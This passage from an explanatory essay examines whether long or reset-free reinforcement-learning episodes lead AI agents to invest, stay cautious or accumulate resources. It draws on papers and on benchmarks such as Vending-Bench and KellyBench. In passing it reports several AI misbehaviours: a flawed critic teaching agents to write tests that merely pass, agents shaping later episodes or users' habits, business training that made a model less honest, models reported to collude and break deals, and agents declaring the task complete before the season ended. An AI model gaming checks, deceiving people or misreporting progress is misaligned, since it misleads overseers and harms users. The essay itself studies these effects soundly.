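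A curriculum avoids this by making the model reliable at the early steps before adding another. Most failures then come from the newest step, which makes them informative. For a 50% chance of completing the task, the error rate per step has to fall to about 7% for a ten-step task and 0.7% for a 100-step task. Rarer errors take more attempts to observe, but the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

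The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that practising them doesn't change the special skills needed for later ones. The experiment also differed greatly from agent work because the model wrote each chain in a single response, without a changing environment. Even after the curriculum, the model failed on nine out of ten chains of five problems. Still, the comparison with training only on long chains suggests that short episodes will remain a large part of training even if the longest ones keep growing.

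Another approach is to make the feedback more specific. In Yin and colleagues' method, the agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that provided important evidence. The training software then compares these citations across attempts at the same question. The agent gets extra credit for a search only if it cites that search in successful attempts and not in failed ones. On a benchmark of difficult search questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8.5 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

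The comparison works well for search questions because different attempts often contain similar searches. It is less suited to a lifetime of survival because the method assumes that each turn contributes independently to the result. That assumption fails when resources carry over from one turn to the next. Storing food, for example, is useful only if the animal survives to eat it. Attempts at a long, open-ended project may also diverge so much that few of their later turns are comparable.

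Long episodes can also fail because the agent runs out of context. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes searches that end this way before the agent answers, so it never receives final feedback. Its remedy is to enlarge the context budget and keep only the most recent tool outputs in full, along with the agent's reasoning and actions.

Taylor's preferred way to handle very long episodes is a critic, a second model that estimates the eventual reward from the agent's current situation. We can write the credit for the step from situation s to situation s′ as

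δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is any reward received during the step, γ is the discount factor and V is the critic's estimate. Suppose γ is 1 and there is no reward until the end. If the critic estimates a half-finished project's chance of success at 30% before the agent fixes a bug and 50% afterwards, the fix gets a credit of +0.2. The system can learn from this credit immediately, even if the project takes another three weeks. Learning from such an estimate is called bootstrapping.

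Unlike a time limit, a critic can preserve the long horizon because it estimates the final outcome. A decision in the second hour can therefore lose credit for trouble it is likely to cause in the eighth. As Taylor explains in the AI Engineer talk, this requires training another model, whose errors introduce bias. A critic can predict distant trouble only if it has learned what leads to it, and it has little opportunity to learn this when few episodes have run to the end. For example, if it wrongly gives high estimates to projects with many passing tests, the agent will learn to write tests that pass.

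### How much information a long episode provides

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that training on long tasks is extremely inefficient because feedback is scarce. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares this training with pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token provides up to about 16 bits of information at the start of pre-training and perhaps three bits later, when the model can already guess most of what comes next.

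A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information for the whole episode. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the agent produces 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 bits if it produces a million. Ord estimates that training on the longest tasks current models can handle may therefore provide about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

A score provides a full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right succeeds in about 37% of 100-step episodes, so each score provides about 0.95 bits. With 1,000 steps, it almost always fails, and each score provides about 0.0007 bits. That is about 1,400 times less information from an episode ten times as long, or about 14,000 times less per step. Developers can avoid most of this loss by choosing tasks that the agent completes about half the time, but an episode ten times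 as long would still provide ten times less information per step.

Ord points out several weaknesses in the argument. Its numbers are upper limits, and a model may not absorb everything pre-training offers. Some bits are also more useful than others, since success or failure at a task nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment usually doesn't. A score with partial credit, like KLong's, can provide more than one bit, although Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

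The practical success of reinforcement learning shows that counting bits is a poor way to predict how much a model will improve. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills. This would weaken the survival argument, which depends on training leaving general tendencies in the weights. But there is some evidence against such narrowness. After the curriculum of primary-school problems, the model trained by Motwani and colleagues doubled its score on a difficult maths competition, from 5.1% to 10.5%, and its score on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. Its geometry score fell slightly, and all of these tests involve formal reasoning, so the transfer was only somewhat broad.

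In a later essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from letting the finished model use 100 times as much computation on each problem. If he is right, companies would soon do better to let agents work longer in ordinary use than to pay for much more training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

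Epoch AI's objection is reasonable, since the companies publish so little. But episode length still affects cost as computing gets cheaper. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and episodes ten times longer, a developer pays the same as before for each pass-or-fail score.

### Whether training has to be as long as the task

Developers could avoid most of these costs if agents trained on short tasks could do long ones. The study by Kim and colleagues suggests they often can. Models trained with shorter sequences of actions did better on longer versions of the same tasks without further training, a result the researchers call horizon generalization.

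Researchers can also shorten a task without changing its goal. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, two methods made training more stable on web navigation, Sudoku and a sliding-block puzzle. One let the agent use larger actions that bundle several steps, and the other divided the goal into subgoals. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) reports a similar benefit from bundling in simulated household tasks, where the agent learned to issue three or four actions at a time and needed far fewer decisions during training. *HiMAC* (2026) uses one policy to set subgoals and another to carry them out within a limited number of steps. A limit that is too low stops the second policy partway through a subgoal, while one that is too high may let it continue after finishing and make mistakes.

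The results of an experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) are much less encouraging. The agent processed tables by choosing between two operations, such as sorting and filtering, at each step. After training on four-step workflows, a small model completed all 20 test workflows of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with 16. The steps in the longer workflows were no more complicated, but from the fifth step of the 16-step workflows onwards, the model chose correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing.

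The results don't directly contradict each other, because the small model learned by copying correct actions, not by reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues also found that the main obstacle was picking out the relevant tables from a larger collection than the model had trained on, rather than length itself. Each step produced another table, and the model normally saw all of them. When the researchers showed it only the contents it needed for the next step, it completed all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of the 20 with 16 steps.

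This may also explain why Kim and colleagues found better transfer. A Sudoku grid stays the same size throughout the game, so late moves look much like early ones. In the table workflows, the consequences of earlier steps accumulate, and an agent trained only on short workflows has never seen so many at once. Good compaction could help by removing what is no longer relevant. But Nie and colleagues used their knowledge of the correct next step to choose what to keep, and a real agent would have to work that out for itself.

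Some losses from shorter training can't be repaired afterwards. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. If training ignores everything after a certain number of steps, the agent may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one whose consequences appear later. A larger model or more data of the same kind won't help. For example, an agent that trains only on the first hour of projects can't learn that a quick fix doubles the work in the tenth hour.

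Shorter episodes are therefore most likely to be enough for long tasks made up of similar, fairly separate steps. Developers have the strongest reason to pay for longer episodes on tasks where early decisions change what the agent can do much later. Those tasks also most resemble an animal's life, so the episodes that matter most to the survival argument may be a small and expensive part of training.

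## A long episode compared with one that never resets

Even a month-long training episode ends with a reset, but the survival argument holds that the reset hardly matters to an agent in the middle of the episode. To test that claim, we need to separate how long an episode lasts from whether its effects persist after the reset.

### Two extreme cases

Suppose a developer trains an agent to run an online shop for a year. At the end of the year, the software adds up the profit and restores the shop to its original state for the next attempt. It simulates the year eight times in parallel so that the algorithm can compare the runs. If the agent drives away its customers in February of one run, it has to manage without them for the rest of that year, but it starts the next attempt with the original customers.

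A second developer gives an agent a million one-minute office tasks, which take almost two years, on a computer that is never reset. A file that the agent deletes in the first week is still missing in the last. But each task is scored separately, at the end of its minute. Suppose the agent spends ten seconds of an early task putting files in order, and this saves a second on every later task. The agent recovers the lost time after ten more tasks and saves more than 11 days by the end. But the tidying can only lower the score of the task in which the agent does it, because the time saved comes in later tasks, so training discourages it.

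In the shop, actions are rewarded for their effects up to a year later, but the shop resets. The office never resets, so effects can last, but only those within the next minute count toward an action's reward. An animal's life combines lasting effects with a long future in which they matter.

The policy with the highest expected profit is the same whether the developer runs the year once or restores the shop and runs it a thousand times. A copy that goes bankrupt in February earns nothing for the next ten months, and the success of the other copies doesn't improve its score. To that extent, the survival argument is right that a long episode can make mistakes as harmful as they are in a world without resets. But resets do change how an agent can find a good policy, because hundreds of copies can go bankrupt and the algorithm can learn from all of them. In a single shop that nobody restores,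 the agent would have to avoid bankruptcy while it was still learning how.

The office resembles a problem that Nguyen and Cheng (2023) describe mathematically in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*. Their episodes have a fixed length, and each begins in the state where the last one ended, unless the agent needs outside help. For a simplified class of environments, they prove that their algorithm needs resets less often over time. With 100 times as many episodes, the upper limit on the number of resets rises only about tenfold. The agent learns to avoid states where it needs help because avoiding resets is a goal separate from earning reward in each episode.

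### When an investment pays for itself

An agent can often give up some reward now to get more later. Training favours this only if enough time remains for the later gain to exceed the reward given up.

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward an hour. It can also stop earning for 10 hours to build a tool, after which it earns 1.5 units an hour. With T hours left, it earns T units without the tool and 1.5 × (T − 10) with it. The tool is worth building if

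1.5 × (T − 10) > T

which simplifies to T > 30. In a six-hour episode, the agent could not even finish the tool, so training would discourage it from starting. In a week-long episode of 168 hours, an agent that builds the tool at once earns 1.5 × 158 = 237 units, against 168 without it.

More generally, an investment that takes c hours and multiplies output by g increases total output if more than gc/(g − 1) hours remain. The table gives this threshold for some other investments.

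| Investment | Time it takes | Output afterwards | Time that must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short script | 5 minutes | 2 times | 10 minutes |
| Tool from the example | 10 hours | 1.5 times | 30 hours |
| The same tool, with an even chance of being useless | 10 hours | 1.25 times on average | 50 hours |
| Minor improvement | 10 hours | 1.05 times | 210 hours |

How long an episode must be to reward investment depends on what the environment offers and how fast the agent works. A half-hour episode can teach an agent to write short scripts, while a week-long one would teach it to turn down the minor improvement. If a faster model can build the 10-hour tool in one hour, the threshold falls from 30 hours to three, and a six-hour episode is long enough. Training could then begin to reward such tools without longer episodes.

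The calculation also assumes that every extra unit counts, which isn't true of a pass-or-fail test. If the agent needs 150 units to pass at the end of the week, it passes with or without the tool, so training doesn't favour building it. If it needs 200, only an agent with the tool can pass. A long episode with an easy test may therefore put no more pressure on an agent to invest than a short one.

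Even if the episode never ends, the tool may not increase the total discounted reward, because a discount also limits how far ahead rewards count. With a discount factor of γ per hour, the rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ) without the tool and 1.5γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) with it, since rewards with the tool are larger but start ten hours later. The tool increases the total only if 1.5γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ to exceed about 0.96.

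For a coding agent that issues a command every 18 seconds, as in the Astropy example, this corresponds to about 0.9998 per command. At 0.995 per command, the agent would never build the tool, even if it ran forever. If the episode has an end and γ is 0.97 an hour, the time that must remain for the tool to be worth building rises from 30 hours without discounting to about 51.

### What happens near the end

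An agent that knows when its episode will end should stop investing before then. In the week-long episode, starting work on the tool is worthwhile during the first 138 hours but not during the last 30. The agent also has less reason to be cautious as the end approaches. Suppose a shortcut earns five units immediately but has a 10% chance of ruining the project, after which the agent earns nothing. If the agent otherwise earns one unit an hour, the expected loss is 0.1 units for each hour remaining, so the shortcut is worthwhile once fewer than 50 hours remain, and throughout a six-hour episode.

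Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents do learn such behaviour when their input includes the remaining time. In a small grid where every move carried a penalty, an agent walked to a goal if it could arrive within the three-step limit, and otherwise stayed where it was. Another agent, stuck behind a queue of cars, could wait safely or risk a collision by overtaking, and it learned to adjust this risk to the time and distance left. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded for moving forward, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance, and the episode ended before lying on the ground could reduce its reward.

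Hiding the time limit would reduce these effects. If the agent faces a constant chance each hour that the episode will end, the calculation is the same as with a discount, and the tool is worthwhile if that chance is below about 4%. But hiding a fixed limit can make learning harder. Pardo and colleagues found that agents that weren't told how much time remained often performed worse, because the same situation is worth more early in an episode than late.

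Designers can instead keep the time limit and change how the algorithm treats it. In a method that Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, the algorithm adds a critic's estimate of the reward the agent would have earned had it continued. With this method, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of 200.

The same method could in principle teach an agent to build the 10-hour tool in six-hour episodes. Suppose γ is 0.99 per hour. After six hours of building, the agent has earned nothing, but it is four hours from earning 1.5 units an hour indefinitely. An accurate critic would value this position at about 144 units, compared with 100 for an agent with no tool and no plans to build one. That difference more than makes up for the six units the agent gave up.

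But the critic would first have to learn what a finished tool is worth. A hopping robot repeats much the same movements every few steps, so short episodes give its critic nearly all the data it needs. If every six-hour episode started in an empty workshop, the critic would never get data on a finished tool. To provide that data, some episodes would have to run longer or begin where earlier ones stopped.

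### What resets do for learning

Resets limit the consequences of failure, but they also help an agent learn in other ways. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains that resets let an agent try different actions from the same state and compare the results. They also get it out of situations that are easier to enter than to leave. A robot, for example, can fall over much more easily than it can get up.

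An experiment by Sharma and colleagues helps separate the harm done by long episodes from the harm done by missing resets. They trained a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to swim to a target, varying the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both performed much worse when resets were rare.

This was surprising for the cheetah, which runs on an endless plane and has no need to return to the start. The researchers attribute its difficulties to bootstrapping, in which the algorithm learns each estimate of future reward from the estimate for the next step. In a long episode, these estimates formed a long chain, which made learning unstable. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps, without moving the cheetah, largely solved the problem.

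The same change to the algorithm didn't fix training for the fish. Once the fish had reached the target, it had to swim away before it could practise getting there again. The cheetah's trouble, then, came from the length of the episode itself, so changing the algorithm was enough. The fish also needed the fresh starts that resets had provided.

Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an agent to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, once the ball was in the cup, the agent could get the highest reward by keeping it there, so it never properly learned to catch it. Their solution, Leave no Trace, trains two policies. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns reward for returning to the starting conditions. Before the forward policy takes each action, the software estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is too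 low, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. People step in only if repeated attempts to return fail.

In a small grid world, a stricter threshold for blocking actions reduced outside resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The agent behaves more cautiously, as we might expect of an animal that can't start again. But the method also rewards a reset policy for returning to the starting state, which is designed to undo the agent's work. If the starting state were an empty workshop, the reset policy would be rewarded for removing any tool the agent had made.

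Animals manage without anyone resetting their surroundings, perhaps partly because those surroundings keep changing. Co-Reyes and colleagues tested this idea in simulated worlds on an eight-by-eight grid. One task was to collect lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. In a static world, agents that trained without resets often got stuck in corners and solved none of the test tasks, while agents with resets solved 12%. When the world changed independently of the agent, those without resets solved 70% and those with resets solved 95%.

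Random changes put the agent in new situations, so they partly replace resets. Too much change made planning difficult and reduced performance. These worlds were tiny, but the results suggest that a long episode in a static environment could be harder to learn from than an animal's life of the same length.

### What researchers mean by learning without resets

The term "reset-free" covers several different problems. In the framework of Sharma and colleagues, the agent receives a starting state once and then trains without further resets, apart from occasional interventions in some versions. The researchers distinguish two objectives. The deployment objective measures how well the resulting policy performs in new episodes that begin from a normal starting state. The continuing objective measures the average reward over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

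These objectives can favour different agents. In one experiment, a robot arm had to close a door. A standard algorithm, trained with very few resets, scored 0 out of 1 when researchers tested its final policy from the normal starting state. A method that alternated between closing and opening the door scored 1. Yet over all of training, the standard algorithm earned about 0.37 units of reward per step, and the alternating method earned about 0.33. An agent can collect reward by leaving the door closed, but has to open it to practise closing it.

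An animal's life is closer to the continuing objective. Language-model developers mostly want the deployment objective, because they sell a model that should do well on a customer's next task. They could therefore remove resets from training and still care little about what the agent accumulated during it.

Much of this research also leaves out death. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that has a single attempt at a new task, such as a robot retrieving an object from a damaged building. The agent can use experience from a related environment, and the method rewards it for returning to situations associated with success in that experience. The method was 20–60% more successful than the alternatives. But the researchers assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so its one life can't end early. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal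 Curricula*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) likewise limit their formulation to environments where the agent can't get permanently stuck.

These assumptions make sense for robotics, where the goal is often to save people from having to reset equipment. They also mean that experiments without resets don't necessarily test survival.

The broader field of continual reinforcement learning studies agents that keep learning throughout their lives. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition by Abel and colleagues under which the best agents must continue learning indefinitely. The paper's own target combines three conditions, none of which implies the others: the agent must receive no outside signals that identify tasks or mark where they begin and end, it must live one uninterrupted life without resets, and it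 must keep learning as it goes.

The year in the shop could meet the first condition, since running the business might be one unbroken job, but it fails the second. The office computer never resets, but the agent receives a million separate tasks. Either agent could work with fixed weights or update them as it goes.

Meinert and colleagues also explain that the end of an episode matters if the agent or its training algorithm depends on the end-of-episode signal, or if a reset restores the environment, allows repeated attempts or erases earlier consequences. Dividing an uninterrupted record into episodes changes nothing by itself. By this standard, the end of the year in the shop matters however long the year is, because eight copies start from the same state and the software restores them all afterwards.

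### Continuous streams of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 for continuous streams of experience, which would let an agent keep adapting to the same surroundings indefinitely. Giving the shop agent two years instead of one would only postpone the reset.

Even when training runs as one continuous stream, developers must decide how far ahead rewards count. A company could run an agent for years but reward it only for how satisfied each customer was within the hour. Like the office agent, it would work in an environment that persists but have little reason to improve it. A continuous stream would also make it difficult to compare eight attempts in the usual way, because the agent would never return to exactly the same situation. Developers might need a critic, or several streams that started out identical, although these would soon diverge.

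Continual learning is also difficult to do with neural networks. Developers commonly train a network first, then keep its weights fixed while it is in use. Meinert and colleagues describe two problems with updating the weights indefinitely. New learning can damage older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and the network can gradually become less able to learn.

One experiment that Meinert and colleagues discuss meets all three of their conditions on a small scale. An agent in a simulated world learned during a single uninterrupted run while the rewards for different objects changed on a schedule it wasn't given. It combined a slowly changing estimate of each action's value with a temporary estimate that adapted quickly. But Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they would like such agents to have, including long-term memory and the ability to plan at several time-scales.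 As of October 2026, they knew of no published evaluation that had shown all ten in one agent.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that the main ability language models lack is learning on the job. He points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers or Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn these skills at work. Patel expected the companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought matching humans might take another five to ten years.

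The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests because, as he acknowledges, teaching common skills once during training is more efficient than having every copy learn them separately. His stronger point is that most jobs also require knowledge specific to a company, which nobody can teach in advance.

Meinert and colleagues count changes to an agent's memory, as well as to its weights, as continual learning, as long as new information can affect later behaviour. A language-model assistant that kept its notes and files for months could therefore learn continually in this sense, even if each of its training episodes had lasted half an hour. Its lasting workspace would give it chances to do work that helps it later, but the benefits wouldn't reinforce that behaviour in its weights unless the developer trained it on the results.

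Patel also relays Beren Millidge's idea of many agents learning on the job and bringing what they learn back to a shared model. Such learning could continue for years without making any single agent's survival very important. If one agent failed after a month, the shared model might still benefit from what that agent had learned and from the work of thousands of others.

### How effects can leak across episodes

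One episode can affect the next through stray files. Training can also favour actions that benefit later episodes, even when each episode is scored only on its own results.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a game in which an agent plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a unit in the current round and raises it by one unit in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns half a unit more per round than one that always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that the learning algorithm optimized only the current round's reward. Ordinary training produced agents that defected, as intended.

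The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This selects among whole agents, somewhat as evolution does over many lifetimes. Agents that had been cooperating tended to score higher because they were benefiting from their earlier choices, so the software copied them. In large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, although each agent was still trained on an objective that ignored the next round.

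This can happen even without selection among agents. In three of five runs with another algorithm, Q-learning, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It seldom changed its behaviour, so one cooperative choice usually followed another. As a result, the algorithm mistakenly credited the current choice with the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an agent's cooperation went to whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. Moving agents didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks but also changed users' interests more.

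The usual reset in language-model training provides stronger protection, because each attempt begins in a fresh copy of the environment and no agent can benefit from earlier work there. The office computer lacks that protection. Suppose a developer trained 20 agents on 20 such computers and repeatedly copied the agents with the best recent scores. Agents that had tidied their files early would work faster later, so the habit could spread even though each task's own score discouraged it.

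Something similar could happen when a company chooses between versions of a model that people already use. If one version has changed its users' habits in ways that make them easier to satisfy, restoring the files on a computer won't undo that change. That version may then score better in a later comparison, although no training episode rewarded it for changing those habits.

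## Resources carried forward

A clean reset stops an agent from benefiting from its work in earlier episodes, but within an episode it can still spend money it earned an hour ago or use a script it wrote that morning. It also has to manage without anything it has wasted. This is called resource carryover. According to the survival argument, long episodes should reward agents for building up resources and looking after them. How much they do depends on the resource, because some run down in any long episode and others do so only if the designer arranges it.

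### What an agent can carry forward

Money and stock are part of the environment. They can limit an agent's choices as soon as it makes a purchase it cannot reverse, so this kind of carryover can occur in a ten-step episode but would not occur in a month of unrelated maths problems.

An agent's working resources are its context window, its token allowance and its time, and every action uses some of them. Liufu and colleagues' limits allow 650 tokens per interaction. At that rate, a 200,000-token window would fill up after about 300 interactions, and a million-token window after about 1,500. An agent that reads long files would fill either window much sooner.

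The agent also produces files, notes and code. These give it more options later if there is enough time to reuse them, which was only ten minutes for the short script in the payback table. They can also limit its options, since an agent that writes a confusing function may have to work around it days later.

A training reset normally removes an agent's context, money and files. In ordinary use, a new session also starts with an empty context, but money and files usually persist. An agent's notes can therefore matter for much longer in ordinary use than they did in training.

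### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, the simulated year of business mentioned earlier, nearly everything depends on money carried forward. Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated and real businesses, created the test. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks a vending machine and sets the prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) says a run takes about 2,000 turns, or five to six per simulated day.

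*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of the rules, gives a starting balance of $500 and a fee of $2 a day. An agent that misses ten days of fees goes bankrupt. The fee is mild, because the starting balance alone would cover it for 250 days. Bad purchases are more dangerous, since the agent can't reverse a payment.

The summary describes GPT-5.1 placing a $439 order that included soda at $2.40 a can, while Gemini 3 Pro answered a quote of $1.50 by asking for 50 to 60 cents. Spent entirely on soda, $439 would buy about 180 cans at $2.40 or 730 at 60 cents. Selling them all at $3 would bring a profit of roughly $110 at the higher purchase price and $1,750 at the lower one. The larger profit would let the agent buy more in its next order.

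The agent also pays for its own output at $100 per million tokens, so 20,000 tokens cost as much as a day's fee. The summary gives total output as 60 to 100 million tokens a run, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000. That total looks too high, as it works out at 30,000 tokens or more per turn, and it may include text that the agent only read. Even a tenth of it would cost about as much as a year of fees. Tokens can be a large expense for real businesses too. Claude models run a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, and Petersson reports that between early March and late June 2026 the shop took in $17,194 while its agent used $15,744 worth of tokens.

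Vending-Bench scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads the summary's leaderboard with an average of $7,204. In Petersson's mid-2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 was first, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the model's result as a record. The $11,182 figure comes from a report on a contest between three models, so it may not be comparable with the scores of agents that worked alone.

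Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times as much. The estimate seems to be based on spending 60 days studying which products sell and then making $206 a day, since 305 days at $206 come to $62,830. An agent with only two months to run would have no reason to do this study, because its run would end before it could use the results.

### Betting through a football season

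*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) links the agent's reward to its remaining money more directly. It comes from General Reasoning, the company whose experience with policy lag came up earlier. Agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with real odds and results. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and odds, can improve its statistical models, and must bet at least a penny. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls. The study scales the starting bankroll to £100,000.

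After each matchday, the agent receives the reward

r = log(W′/W)

where W is its bankroll before the bets and W′ its bankroll afterwards. Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth. Halving the bankroll therefore costs exactly as much reward as doubling it earns.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly make a bet that it wins 60% of the time, and a win pays as much as the agent staked. To get the highest expected reward, it should stake 20% of its money each time. This follows from the Kelly criterion, which gives the best fraction to stake as

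f = (rp − (1 − p))/r

where p is the chance of winning and r is now the profit per pound staked, here 1. If the agent wins 72 of 120 bets, as we would expect on average, it ends with about 11 times its original money. If it stakes half its money each time, the same 72 wins leave it with less than 2%, although every single bet was in its favour.

If the reward were the final sum of money instead of its logarithm, staking everything on every bet would give the highest expected reward. Nearly every run would end in ruin within a few bets, but a run that won all 120 would make so much that the average would still be higher than with smaller bets. So carryover alone doesn't teach an agent to look after its money, because the result also depends on how the designer scores what is left. With the logarithm, ruin would count as minus infinity, so a developer who trained on this reward would need to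 set some floor.

Grady and colleagues tested each model five times:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. These models date from the first months of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The task is also hard for anyone, since the bookmakers' odds include a margin of around 5.3%. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it couldn't beat the market and sensibly kept its money by betting pennies for the rest of the season.

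Many of the other losses had little to do with the difficulty of predicting football. One Kimi K2.5 run wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion but never used it, and ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. Runs that kept adapting to new results lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never did. The stronger models were also the ones that adapted, so general ability may explain part of the gap.

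*KellyBench* requires agents to carry resources forward over hundreds of steps, and most of them handle this badly. This is some evidence that their training gave them little practice with this kind of problem. Andon Labs' radio stations, which AI agents run as real businesses, provide similar evidence. Petersson reports that Claude sold a $250 advertising slot on its station but tended to spend the station's income almost at once, partly on new songs. New songs could be an investment in keeping listeners, but he saw little sign of a longer-term plan.

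*EcoGym* (2026) extends this kind of test with an open-source version of the original Vending-Bench and two other simulated economies. In one, the score is income from freelance work, and in the other it is the number of people who use a service each day. The resource to build up in the second is presumably an audience, so what carries over needn't be money.

### Evidence from training

Vending-Bench 2, KellyBench and EcoGym test models without changing their weights, so the results can't show that training on long episodes produces a tendency to accumulate resources. To find out whether it does, developers would have to train models in similar environments.

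*KellyBench* is partly ready for this use. It includes three earlier football seasons (2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21) that Grady and colleagues set aside for training, but their published comparison tests already trained models on the 2023–24 season.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi's review of the company's safety report on that model, Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, on business techniques and on dealing with adversarial agents. The company noticed that this training made the model less honest and left it out for Opus 4.8.

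Opus 4.8 then did much worse at running the vending machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. Petersson attributes the decline to the missing business training.

The company's post suggests a different cause. With both models at their maximum reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore filled its context window sooner and had to compact it more than twice as often, which may have made it lose important information. At a lower setting, where it used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, it did much better but still worse than Opus 4.7. Compaction can't easily explain that remaining gap, but the missing training could.

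So at least one leading developer has probably trained a model on skills that help it hold on to money. But neither account gives the length of the training episodes or indicates whether money carried over from one decision to the next. An episode could have been a ten-minute negotiation with a dishonest supplier or a simulated year. There appears to be no public account of a large developer training a model to run a business over thousands of steps.

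### Learning what to remember

Developers have published much more about training agents to do compaction, which means summarising the context to make room when the window is full. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent can find it again, so the choice of what to keep limits what the agent can do later.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer to write these summaries. Cassano and Rush explain the procedure in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens. The software then prompts it to summarise, gives it space to think, and restarts it with the summary and a few other details, such as its plan and remaining tasks. Composer may repeat this cycle several times on a hard problem.

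At the end of the episode, the algorithm applies the final reward to every token in the chain, so training reinforces or discourages the summaries along with the commands. As with any outcome reward, a good summary loses credit if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake.

Cassano and Rush compared the trained method with a carefully written prompt that listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to keep. The prompted summaries averaged over 5,000 tokens, while Composer's needed only about 1,000. The trained method also halved the performance loss from compaction at limits of both 80,000 and 40,000 tokens. This is a company's report on its own product and benchmark, but the comparison at two limits makes it more convincing.

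In one example, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000, which recorded the changes it had made, the errors it had fixed and the problems that remained. Composer addressed the list of remaining work to "the next assistant", as if another worker would take over.

Other developers train compaction too. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that training with compaction raised one open model's success on a coding benchmark by 7 percentage points, to 66.8%, and on a set of command-line tasks by 3.1 points, to 24.5%. The same method was part of the training for GLM-5.2, which ranked second in Petersson's vending results. Its ranking may be unrelated to compaction training, but an agent needs some way to carry information past its context window to remember its suppliers for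 a simulated year.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI saw it work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The announcement doesn't explain how the training worked or how long its episodes were, so the 24-hour figure applies only to the finished model.

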